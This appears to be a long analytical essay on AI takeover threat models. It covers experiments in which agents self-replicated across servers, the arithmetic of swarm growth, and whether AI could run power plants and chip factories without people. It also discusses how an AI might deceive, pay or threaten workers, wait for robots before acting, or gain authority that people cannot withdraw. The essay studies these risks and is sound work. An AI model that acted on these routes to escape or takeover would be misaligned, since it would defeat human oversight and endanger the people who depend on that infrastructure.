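The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is striking, but the Claude and GPT models were installing another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The researchers gave them its weights because their own stay on their developers' servers. A Claude model that spread this way would leave behind weaker Qwen models, which might share its instructions but not necessarily any aims it had acquired in training. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights and then find much more hardware.

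Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened.

The targets were deliberately easy. Each had a single weakness, no defensive software and the necessary chips, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues didn't test whether the agent could find vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they think would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Few servers on the internet have such chips.

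Whether a population of copies grows can be worked out in the same way as for an epidemic. If each copy makes *a* attempts before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the population grows only when

*a* × *p* > 1

Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour would make 240 before it was removed. At a 6% success rate, it would leave about 14 new copies. If fewer than one attempt in 240 succeeded, the copies would die out, and a rate that low is quite possible against real defences. The calculation assumes that the copies never run out of targets, but agents that need rare chips would do so much sooner than an ordinary computer worm.

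Hardware may not limit AI agents for long. Qwen3.6-27B fits on the best gaming graphics cards, so a private computer could run it. The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, estimates that the best openly available models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If models that fit on one card keep improving, agents of a given ability will need fewer of the chips that only large companies own. But the leading systems will presumably still need data centres, and the defenders will have those systems.

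### Whether a swarm could take over the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects agents to overcome these obstacles much sooner than most security experts do. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes his worry that within 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he gave no probability that a swarm would do this.

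Most of the computer scientists quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* consider such a takeover unlikely. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the internet is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. It has no central switch, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. John Thickstun of Cornell University says a large-scale takeover would need an enormous amount of compute, but the chips are scarce and governments restrict their export. He thinks agents would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas sees the same limit for criminals, who would need dedicated computers for long enough to do serious harm.

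Thickstun's objection holds only if every hijacked machine has to run a capable model, which nearly all devices on the internet are too weak to do. The devices in a botnet can run much simpler programs. In 2016 the Mirai botnet controlled about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices with a very small program. Agents running on a few thousand chips could write such programs and direct millions of devices, so a shortage of chips would limit the number of agents much more than the number of devices they controlled.

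Those few thousand chips would still be a weak point. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, observes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going, while an AI swarm needs models and compute. A company that sells access to its model can monitor a swarm and cut it off. Attackers who use open models avoid that but still have to pay for compute. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The leash works only if somebody knows which customer to cut off, and it would fail if the swarm were running unnoticed on a large company's own chips or on stolen ones.

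Misra's argument about diversity holds only if weaknesses vary as much as devices do. Some do, but many organizations rely on the same software. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global impact. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed computers in airlines and hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Failures in shared software can spread very quickly, but this one affected far less than the entire internet.

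For Amodei's worry to come true, agents would have to find weaknesses across a very wide range of equipment, keep the chips that direct the attack out of their owners' reach, and break back into machines faster than people could repair them. Defenders using similar AI would also have to be slower to find and fix the same weaknesses. Nobody has shown agents keeping control of machines against organized defenders, as "persistent" requires, and Amodei gave few details of how they would do it.

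Some of the disagreement comes from the word "entire". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible, and that asking what "take over" means operationally would be more useful. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, was closer to Amodei's view. He said that AI agents could in principle take over the internet, and compared them to an invasive species that displaces what was there before.

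A swarm that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within Amodei's window seems much more plausible than one that held the whole internet. Agents can do damage in days, even if they later lose every machine they took. To hold the internet, a swarm would have to survive for months while governments and companies searched for its chips, and highly capable agents would need data centres that investigators already know how to find.

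## Whether machines could run power plants, chip factories and robots without people

Agents that kept investigators out of a data centre would still depend on the people who supply it with electricity, cooling and spare parts. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (March 2026), Noah Smith sets this problem aside by making a bet about AI that is granted permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots and full automation of its own production. He admits he might be wrong about the AI of March 2026, but doubts he would still be wrong three or four years later. He suggests that people who don't want to hand over the planet should think about restricting at least one of the three.

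### Smith's three conditions in late 2026

AI is closest to meeting the condition of autonomy. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem ran for 88 hours. But owners can end such a run whenever they like, and 88 hours is short next to the years it takes to build a chip factory. Language models also don't learn from their work as people do, because their parameters normally stay fixed after training. Agents get round this by writing notes and reading them later. That can work for a project of a few days, but it is much less clear that it would work for a power station, where somebody has to remember why a colleague changed a valve six years ago.

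Smith doesn't claim that the other two conditions are close to being met. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written earlier in 2026, he called robotics "fairly rudimentary" and expected AI to need humans to act for it in the physical world for years. In his account, AI would have to control the whole chain from mining and refining minerals to making chips and robots and building data centres. An AI that controlled all of it would control its own reproduction and could do without people.

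In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep growing its own population after a plague had killed every human. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

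Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that robots are limited mainly by their AI, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also too clumsy, fragile and expensive to repair. Cotra also thinks it more likely that a superintelligence could skip robots and invent something like tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. A human-level system probably couldn't invent such machines, so it would need either robots or people.

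### What keeps a model running

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW) and roughly 1.5% of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI site in September 2026, drew about 946 megawatts (MW), nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If each chip ran one copy of a trillion-parameter model, the 160,000 copies estimated earlier would need about 225 MW, a quarter of what Colossus 2 draws. The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's example would need 420 GW, more than seven times the average combined draw of all data centres in 2025. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, which would lower that figure, but that many copies would still need many new power stations, which people currently have to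 build.

Most power stations need a continuous supply of fuel. A coal plant large enough to power Colossus 2 would burn about 9,000 tonnes a day, and a gas plant relies on pipelines and compressor stations. A nuclear reactor can run for up to two years without refuelling, but it needs operators the whole time. The grid also has to match supply to demand from second to second. In April 2025 the electricity systems of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and engineers took until the next morning to restore them with help from neighbouring grids.

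Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A 946 MW site that removed all this heat by evaporating water would need about 1.4 million litres an hour. Many sites use other methods that take less water, but every site needs pumps or fans. If the cooling stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes. The cooling systems also need technicians to fix leaks and clean filters.

Chips also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty chips and their memory caused 220 of them, equivalent to about 9 failures per 100 chips a year. Software handled nearly all the interruptions by restarting the work, and only three needed substantial work by engineers. Software is therefore already good at working around broken parts, but someone still has to replace them. If 9% of the chips were lost each year and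 none were replaced, half would be gone in about seven years. The real loss might be slower, since some faulty chips work again after a restart.

Making replacements takes far more people. TSMC employs more than 80,000 and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Much of the very pure quartz used to make silicon comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines in 2024. Lee adds that textbooks leave out a lot of what the staff know, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

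Cotra gives two answers. Companies could train AI on that unwritten knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Training on the knowledge requires the workers' cooperation, or at least their data. Trial and error takes time, and the machines would have much more of it for some jobs than for others. The table gives rough estimates.

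| Work that people stop doing | When computing would begin to fail |
|---|---|
| Balancing the grid and clearing faults | Within hours or days |
| Delivering fuel | After one to three days on a data centre's own diesel, weeks or months at a coal plant with a full stockpile |
| Maintaining pumps, chillers and filters | Within days or months |
| Replacing failed chips | Gradually, over several years |
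| Making chips and the machines that make them | Once the existing chips wear out |

Chip factories are probably the hardest part to automate, but electricity is more urgent. If machines suddenly lost all human help, they might have only a few days to learn to run a grid, but years to learn to make chips.

Dependence on electricity also makes the largest sites easy to stop. Even without the owners' records, investigators could find one by its transmission lines or gas turbines and by its heat, which satellites can detect. Staff at a substation can disconnect it by opening a few circuit breakers. Its batteries and diesel generators then last a day or two.

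Agents might try to prevent this by attacking the software that controls the grid. Hackers attacked such software in Ukraine in December 2015 and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The electricity companies sent crews to the substations to switch the power back on by hand, which they did within hours. People at a breaker can generally override software if they know what is happening and want to. Disconnecting every large site in the world at once would be much harder, because governments that distrust one another would all have to agree, and businesses and hospitals would lose services they rely on.

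### What robots can do so far

Factories already have many robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. There is one for every 66 manufacturing employees worldwide, and one for every nine in South Korea. Most of them repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on a car thousands of times, and don't respond to problems outside it, such as a burst pipe in the next room.

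Companies hope that humanoid robots will take over some of the remaining work, because they can move around buildings designed for people. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. About 4,000 of them went to manufacturing (13%) and warehousing (5%), while more than 60% went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months and that industrial use was still mainly experimental. Chinese makers accounted for over 97% of shipments in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

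The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. It did only this task for eleven months, in an area BMW had prepared for it, while people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with whatever went wrong. The robot averaged about 26 hours a week, less than a full-time job.

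A Chinese maker of wheel bearings uses 15 humanoid robots at 15 stations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they take 35–40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm. After some 15,000 practice grasps, they succeed more than 98% of the time. A robot that loads 90 parts an hour and fails at 2% of them still fails nearly twice an hour, and in a staffed factory a worker deals with those failures. The same article predicts that humanoids will be unable to do the wiring, welding and painting in car production for at least another eight years.

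*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) surveys what autonomous robots of any shape could do in February 2026. Robots already delivered food, inspected remote infrastructure, and picked varied items in warehouses with over 99% reliability. They were much worse at fiddly work. No robot had attempted the survey's test of connecting the cables inside an ordinary PC case, which is close to what a data-centre technician does. Robots were also typically 3–10 times slower than people. They can make up for some of that by working twenty hours a day, so Rivière and Denain consider speed less of a problem than transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places the robot hasn't trained on.

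Robots have since become better at working in unfamiliar places. In September Figure tested robots on household tasks in 30 homes they had not trained in. They completed 56% of the tasks, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This large gain from one change in training supports Cotra's view that robots' brains are the main bottleneck. But robots that fail to finish 44% of household tasks aren't reliable enough to look after a power station.

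Hardware is improving as well. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or beat human dexterity, and that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But no robot hand comes near the human sense of touch, which can easily find a single grain of sand. Durability is another problem. Wires that bend with every movement eventually break, and one maker wants its wires to survive 20 million bends. Maintenance mostly requires a robot to do the same thing hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory, which is much harder than doing it once.

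### What would happen if the workers were gone

If an AI killed or drove out the people who maintain its infrastructure, it would soon lose its own electricity. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which human-level systems exterminate humanity soon, and it is why RAND's extinction study required an AI to be able to keep operating without people. The prospect of losing electricity wouldn't deter a system that didn't care about surviving. Such a system could cause a catastrophe, but it couldn't rule anyone if it stopped running soon afterwards.

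One reply is that a few machines could survive on what people left behind. Suppose an AI running on two H100s has some solar panels and a pair of remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more panels and chips from empty buildings, and each new pair of chips could run another copy of the AI without a power grid. The AI could then take as long as it needed to work out how to make chips. It also wouldn't have to copy today's chip industry, which people designed to be cheap. With no competitors, it could use slower and simpler methods.

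The electricity is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Two H100s with their share of the server and cooling need about 2.8 kilowatts. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps 60 watts on average, counting nights and clouds, so the pair would need nearly 50 panels and a large set of batteries. The world has far more panels than that. The robots are the difficulty, because they have to keep themselves going as well as everything else. If a robot works for *L* hours before it breaks down, spends a share *s* of that time on other jobs, and needs *H* robot-hours to repair or replace, including making the parts, the robot population can sustain itself only when

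(1 − *s*) × *L* > *H*

Suppose a robot lasts 1,000 hours and spends 80% of them on panels, batteries and chips, leaving 200 hours for repairing other robots. A repair that takes a person 40 hours would take a robot 120–400 hours at the speeds Rivière and Denain found, so the robots might or might not be able to keep up their numbers. With the robots of 2026, failure looks much more likely, because they can't yet do most repairs at any speed. Salvaged robots would provide spare parts for a while, but only a limited number exist. An AI that removed its human workers under these conditions would be taking a very large risk.

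The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues more generally that intelligence alone does not dig mines or build factories. He is right, and the need for physical work limits how fast even a superintelligence could move, unless it found some radically different technology. It limits human-level systems more, since they can't count on such an invention. But the argument is much weaker against an AI that can still employ people, because people with good plans and money routinely hire others to dig mines.

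### Whether people would keep the machines running

If the machines left people in their jobs, those people would have little reason to stop working. Power station staff already sell electricity to strangers, and they would keep doing so because the same grid supplies their own homes. Without having to recruit or deceive them, the AI would only need to prevent them from cutting off its data centres specifically. Most of them would have no reason to do that until somebody told them what was running there.

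Deception works best while workers have no reason to ask questions. A miner in Chile doesn't know which chip the copper will end up in, and a technician who replaces a server may not know what it is running. But once the machines openly gave orders to governments, both would know what they were working for, and the machines would have to rely on pay and threats.

An AI that relied on human workers could harm itself by carrying out a threat against them. Smith's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* points out that practically all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and that AI will soon write that software. An AI could then stop the machinery with a malicious update, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Smith thinks other AI systems could probably repair the damage. Even if they couldn't, the AI would be starving the people who kept it running. It could more credibly threaten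 a single region, or a single power company that refused to cooperate. Forced workers can also do a job badly on purpose, as forced labourers in German arms factories did during the Second World War. A chip factory is much easier to sabotage than an arms factory because tiny amounts of contamination can ruin its output.

Pay is probably the most effective of the three, and people might accept a lot of direction along with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires smarter AI but not better robots. Some of this already happens at Hyundai's factory in Singapore, where robots do about half of all tasks. According to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), robot dogs there followed human workers and recorded what they did, and an AI raised an alarm if the result differed from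 the standard. Hyundai controlled the system and could switch it off, but the workers' day might not look very different if the AI were pursuing its own goals.

Cotra describes an extreme version, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that a society could work like this a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks thousands of workers might be enough once robots do nearly everything else, but Lee expects it would take tens of millions, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are all over the world and each needs somebody nearby.

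Nobody has counted how many people today's AI depends on. Cotra guesses tens of millions. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99% of the work, the equivalent of 300,000 full-time workers would still be needed. A strike by that many people could stop the machines, but organizing one across dozens of countries would be very difficult. If only a few hundred people were needed, an AI could rely on people who wanted it to win or whom it had bribed or frightened.

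*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites Cotra for the claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. This seems too strong, and in her interview with Lee, Cotra makes the claim only about extinction. No human ruler has ever been self-sufficient. Dictators depend on farmers, engineers and soldiers who could bring them down by all stopping work on the same day. Some dictatorships have still lasted for decades, because nobody wants to be the first to stop. But dictators also have police to deter people from stopping. An AI without capable robots would need human police, so it would first have to control an institution that people obey.

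### What it costs a machine to wait

A patient AI might avoid these difficulties by behaving well until people have built the robots themselves. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the machines kill people only after a robot economy can support the machines. Companies already want to build what the AI needs, so the strategy requires no secret factory or superhuman technology. Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that Samsung plans to make its factories around the world fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents in charge of them. The logistics company GXO may use up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

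Cotra expects the strongest pressure to automate in chipmaking, where TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand from AI companies. Lee isn't sure that robots would help much there, since chip factories have presumably automated most of their routine work already and are short of experienced staff. He also expects specialized robots to do 95–99% of most jobs and people to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If he is right, ordinary business would bring AI close to self-sufficiency, but AI would still need people for a long time.

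The wait would be long even if robot production kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research expects shipments to exceed 50,000 humanoids in 2026. The table shows when the total would reach 30 million, on the generous assumption that each robot can replace one of the workers in Cotra's guess and never wears out. It also shows the chance that one particular AI system would still exist by then with its aims unchanged, using invented risks of 10% and 30% a year that it is detected, retrained or replaced.

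| Yearly growth in production | 30 million robots by | System lasts at 10% yearly risk | System lasts at 30% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as in the year to mid-2026 | 2031 | 59% | 17% |
| Twofold | 2035 | 39% | 4% |
| 50% | 2040 | 23% | Under 1% |

Even 30% is probably too low for a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 within nine months. At that pace, a system that waited until 2035 would have about thirty successors. Each might have different aims, and each would help its developer look for problems in older systems. An AI with so little time has less reason to wait for good odds, so people would probably see some failed attempts first.

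The argument from patience doesn't depend on any one system surviving, however. If developers keep training systems in ways that produce similar hostile aims, a system in 2035 can use robots that people built while its predecessors were in service, even if none of those predecessors planned for this. Delay then does the machines very little harm, and people lose some bargaining power with every job they automate.

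People could slow that loss by keeping a few jobs for themselves. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a site like Colossus 2 costs about $500 million a year. Employing twenty people trained and authorized to disconnect the site by hand, at $150,000 each, would cost $3 million a year.

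## How much control over institutions machines already have

Machines that controlled institutions could make up for much of their lack of robots and electricity, because people would do the physical work if they considered the orders legitimate. Twenty people who can disconnect a data centre offer little protection if their employer lets an AI decide when they may do so. Machines might not have to seize this control, since companies and governments already give AI systems work that carries some authority. The danger depends on how much authority they give and how easily people could take it back.

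### Why people might hand over control

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that AI systems will come to run the power grid, the financial system and the internet without any hostile act, because humans will give them control "willingly and enthusiastically". The essay is one author's opinion, which the institute doesn't necessarily share.

If an AI makes something cheaper or more reliable, some business will connect it to its operations. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and everybody soon comes to expect gains like that. Most organizations also switch to a more capable system when one appears, so the first AI able to threaten humanity will probably already be running a good part of the economy.

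The essay then argues that people will miss the chance to take back control. Suppose a hospital that saves 100 lives a week begins to save 200 with AI. Removing the AI wouldn't feel like a return to normal, because 100 more patients would die each week. A shutdown would also need wide agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

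The Edison story is weak evidence, because nobody would have suffered if the lights had stayed on. On 11 September 2001 the US government grounded all civil aviation, and about 4,500 aircraft landed within hours. One authority could give that order, and people could see the danger on television. People can evidently shut down a vital system quickly in a visible emergency. An AI that had worked well for years and that only some experts distrusted would be much harder to shut down, particularly if several countries had to act together.

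*Takeover Not Required* argues that oversight would fail because people couldn't follow a superintelligence's plans. That part of its argument doesn't carry over to human-level systems, since a competent accountant can follow another accountant's work. But no accountant can follow the work of 160,000 others, so human-level systems might still escape review by producing more work than people can check.

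### How institutions could stop depending on people

People could lose their influence even if no AI wanted power, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems can't work without people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them educated and reasonably content.

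Institutions respond to people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. AI could remove that need. If machines did most of the work, companies would pay less in wages and governments would get their tax revenue from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Machines could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections might continue, but voters would have little leverage over the government.

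Healthy institutions may not be able to correct failing ones. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying against the tax. People might even grow richer for a while as their share of influence fell. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they could no longer afford necessities.

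Each AI in this account may be doing what its owner asked, so the outcome is closer to what Bales calls disenfranchisement than to a takeover. But it could make a takeover much easier, because a hostile system that appeared late in the process would face people who had no army of their own and couldn't stop it by striking or withholding taxes.

The process has barely begun by the measures Kulveit and colleagues give. It requires machines that are better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including physical work that robots aren't ready for. However, it doesn't require superintelligence, and cheap human-level systems in very large numbers might be enough.

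Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account every change makes the next loss of influence more likely, and nobody organizes effectively against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as a door that people decide whether to go through. People also act on their expectations. Just as a sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money, the expectation of powerful AI might set off a major social conflict before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

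The objection is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and coordinate, but it mainly describes the pressures against doing so. People have sometimes overcome such pressures. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis, after decades of protest. This suggests that a society can give up a useful technology, though it took Germany 21 years from its first phase-out law in 2002.

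### A scale for access

How much control an AI has over a decision depends on what people must do to stop it. There are four levels:

- Advice. The AI recommends something, and nothing happens unless a person acts on it.
- Action with approval. The AI can carry out a step once a person has agreed to it.
- Action without approval. The AI acts on its own, and people can stop or correct it if they notice.
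- Authority that people can no longer withdraw. People try to take the decision back and fail, because the AI prevents them or because they can't bear the cost of doing without it.

The scale applies to one kind of decision at a time. A shop whose AI orders stock without approval has given up very little control if the manager can replace the AI tomorrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that people have control at different levels and can lose it at a lower level without losing it higher up. It also argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

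Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, offers a way to limit access before anything goes wrong. It focuses on three things outside the AI itself, which are its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where the AI works and what job it does there. An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents runs a much smaller risk than one that uses the same AI to choose targets. Affordances are the AI's means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what it may do with them. An AI might be able to read a social media site without being allowed to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site.

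Their main advice is to give a system only the affordances and permissions that its task requires. They would refuse some uses whatever the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons. This approach doesn't require anyone to know exactly how capable the AI is. Researchers disagree about which abilities would be enough for a loss of control, but a company can easily check whether its AI has the password to the payments system. The approach fails if permissions exist only as instructions that the AI can ignore, or if the AI persuades somebody to grant it more permissions.

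Stix and colleagues don't expect these limits to last, because wider access will bring profits and military advantages. They think society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control. After that, either wrong aims or a malfunction could trigger the loss of control. They give no date or probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar pressure on companies to loosen limits on access when safeguards are costly or take a long time to develop.

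### Where present uses fall on the scale

Governments gave programs authority to act well before the programs were intelligent. From 2016, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt estimated welfare recipients' earnings by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. It then sent demands for repayment, mostly without anyone checking them. The estimates were wrong for people with irregular work. The government dropped the method in November 2019 after a legal challenge, and a court later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The calculation was little more than division, so a system doesn't need much intelligence to have power over people if an institution acts on its output.

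An AI's official title can overstate its authority. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would free government tenders from corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella, so on paper he can take back any authority it has.

Armed forces have gone further in practice. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, the system formally needed human approval, but that approval was hardly a check, since one person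 working at that speed could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

A dispute in early 2026 gives some idea of how long a military might need to remove an AI. Anthropic said that US national security agencies were using its model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company refused to let them use it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Going by the company's description, Claude mostly gave advice, and rival models were available, so replacing a system that commanded drones would presumably be harder.

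Google's cooling system shows how an AI's access to infrastructure can grow. At first the AI made recommendations and operators carried them out. By 2018, about two years later, Google was letting it adjust the cooling every few minutes without approval for each change. Operators set the limits and could return to manual control at any time. Google apparently gave the AI direct control because the system worked and checking each recommendation took effort.

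AI companies have given machines the most access to their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the head of Microsoft as putting AI's share of his company's code at 30% in 2025. These figures don't show who checks the code. But the tens of thousands of agents on Anthropic's internal platform can act without a person's approval, once an automated monitor has cleared each step. Some of what they write may also end up in the tools that train and monitor later models, and Shulman's account of a takeover begins with the corruption of those tools.

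Most other businesses are far behind. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Census Bureau's survey found that 22% of US firms of all sizes were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months before. That 22% includes firms where someone only uses a chatbot to polish a letter, so it is a poor measure of how much authority AI has.

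Formal figures can also miss the influence AI has when people act on its advice without checking it. Lawyers have done this by citing cases that a chatbot invented. The RAND researcher who believes that a distributed superintelligence already exists describes AI as "oozing" into everyday decisions in largely invisible ways. That seems right as a description of how people use AI. But even if many officials follow a chatbot's advice, they can stop at any time, and the advice serves a common plan only if the chatbot has one.

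| Use | Level of access | How people withdrew it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' chatbots | Advice | Check the answer or ignore it |
| Claude in US defence, early 2026 | Mostly advice | A phase-out of six months |
| Lavender, as its officers described it | Action with approval, often in 20 seconds | Give officers longer, or stop using the list |
| Google's cooling system | Action without approval | Return to manual control |
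| Anthropic's internal agents | Action without a person's approval | Stop the agents, once somebody notices a problem |
| Robodebt | Action without approval | A legal challenge, after more than three years |

None of these uses reaches the fourth level. People have delegated a surprising amount, but so far they can still take it back.

### Whether people will keep the limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. Invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators move slowly.

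Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A brilliant system can do little without money, tools and permission, which come from people. They therefore put more weight on limiting what AI can do in the world than on limiting how capable it becomes. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as granting the fewest permissions a task needs, auditing what a system has done, and building it to fail safely. In the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work.

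If power comes from position, however, even a system of modest ability can be powerful in the right one, as Robodebt was. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a good case that capability alone isn't enough for a takeover. It is much less reassuring about access, because it relies on people continuing to grant access slowly and carefully.

The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that people are slow to adopt AI. It cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a single year. Use can therefore spread very quickly, even in a profession that is supposed to be cautious and whose rules discourage it. But the study doesn't show that AI gains authority as quickly, since a lawyer still signs the document and answers for it.

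Competition might close that gap. *Takeover Not Required* describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI traders. One has a team check every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on companies in general, and on countries that fear falling behind their rivals militarily.

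The example assumes that blind trust rarely goes wrong. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, placed a flood of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue and a competitor bought it the next year. Suppose a firm gains *g* dollars a day by dropping its checks, and each day there is a probability *q* of a failure that costs it *L* dollars. Dropping the checks pays when

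*g* > *q* × *L*

If a firm gains $1 million a day by dropping its checks and a failure costs $440 million, it should keep the checks unless failures would happen less than once every 440 days. As AI gets more reliable, the daily chance of failure, *q*, falls, and it makes sense for more firms to stop checking.

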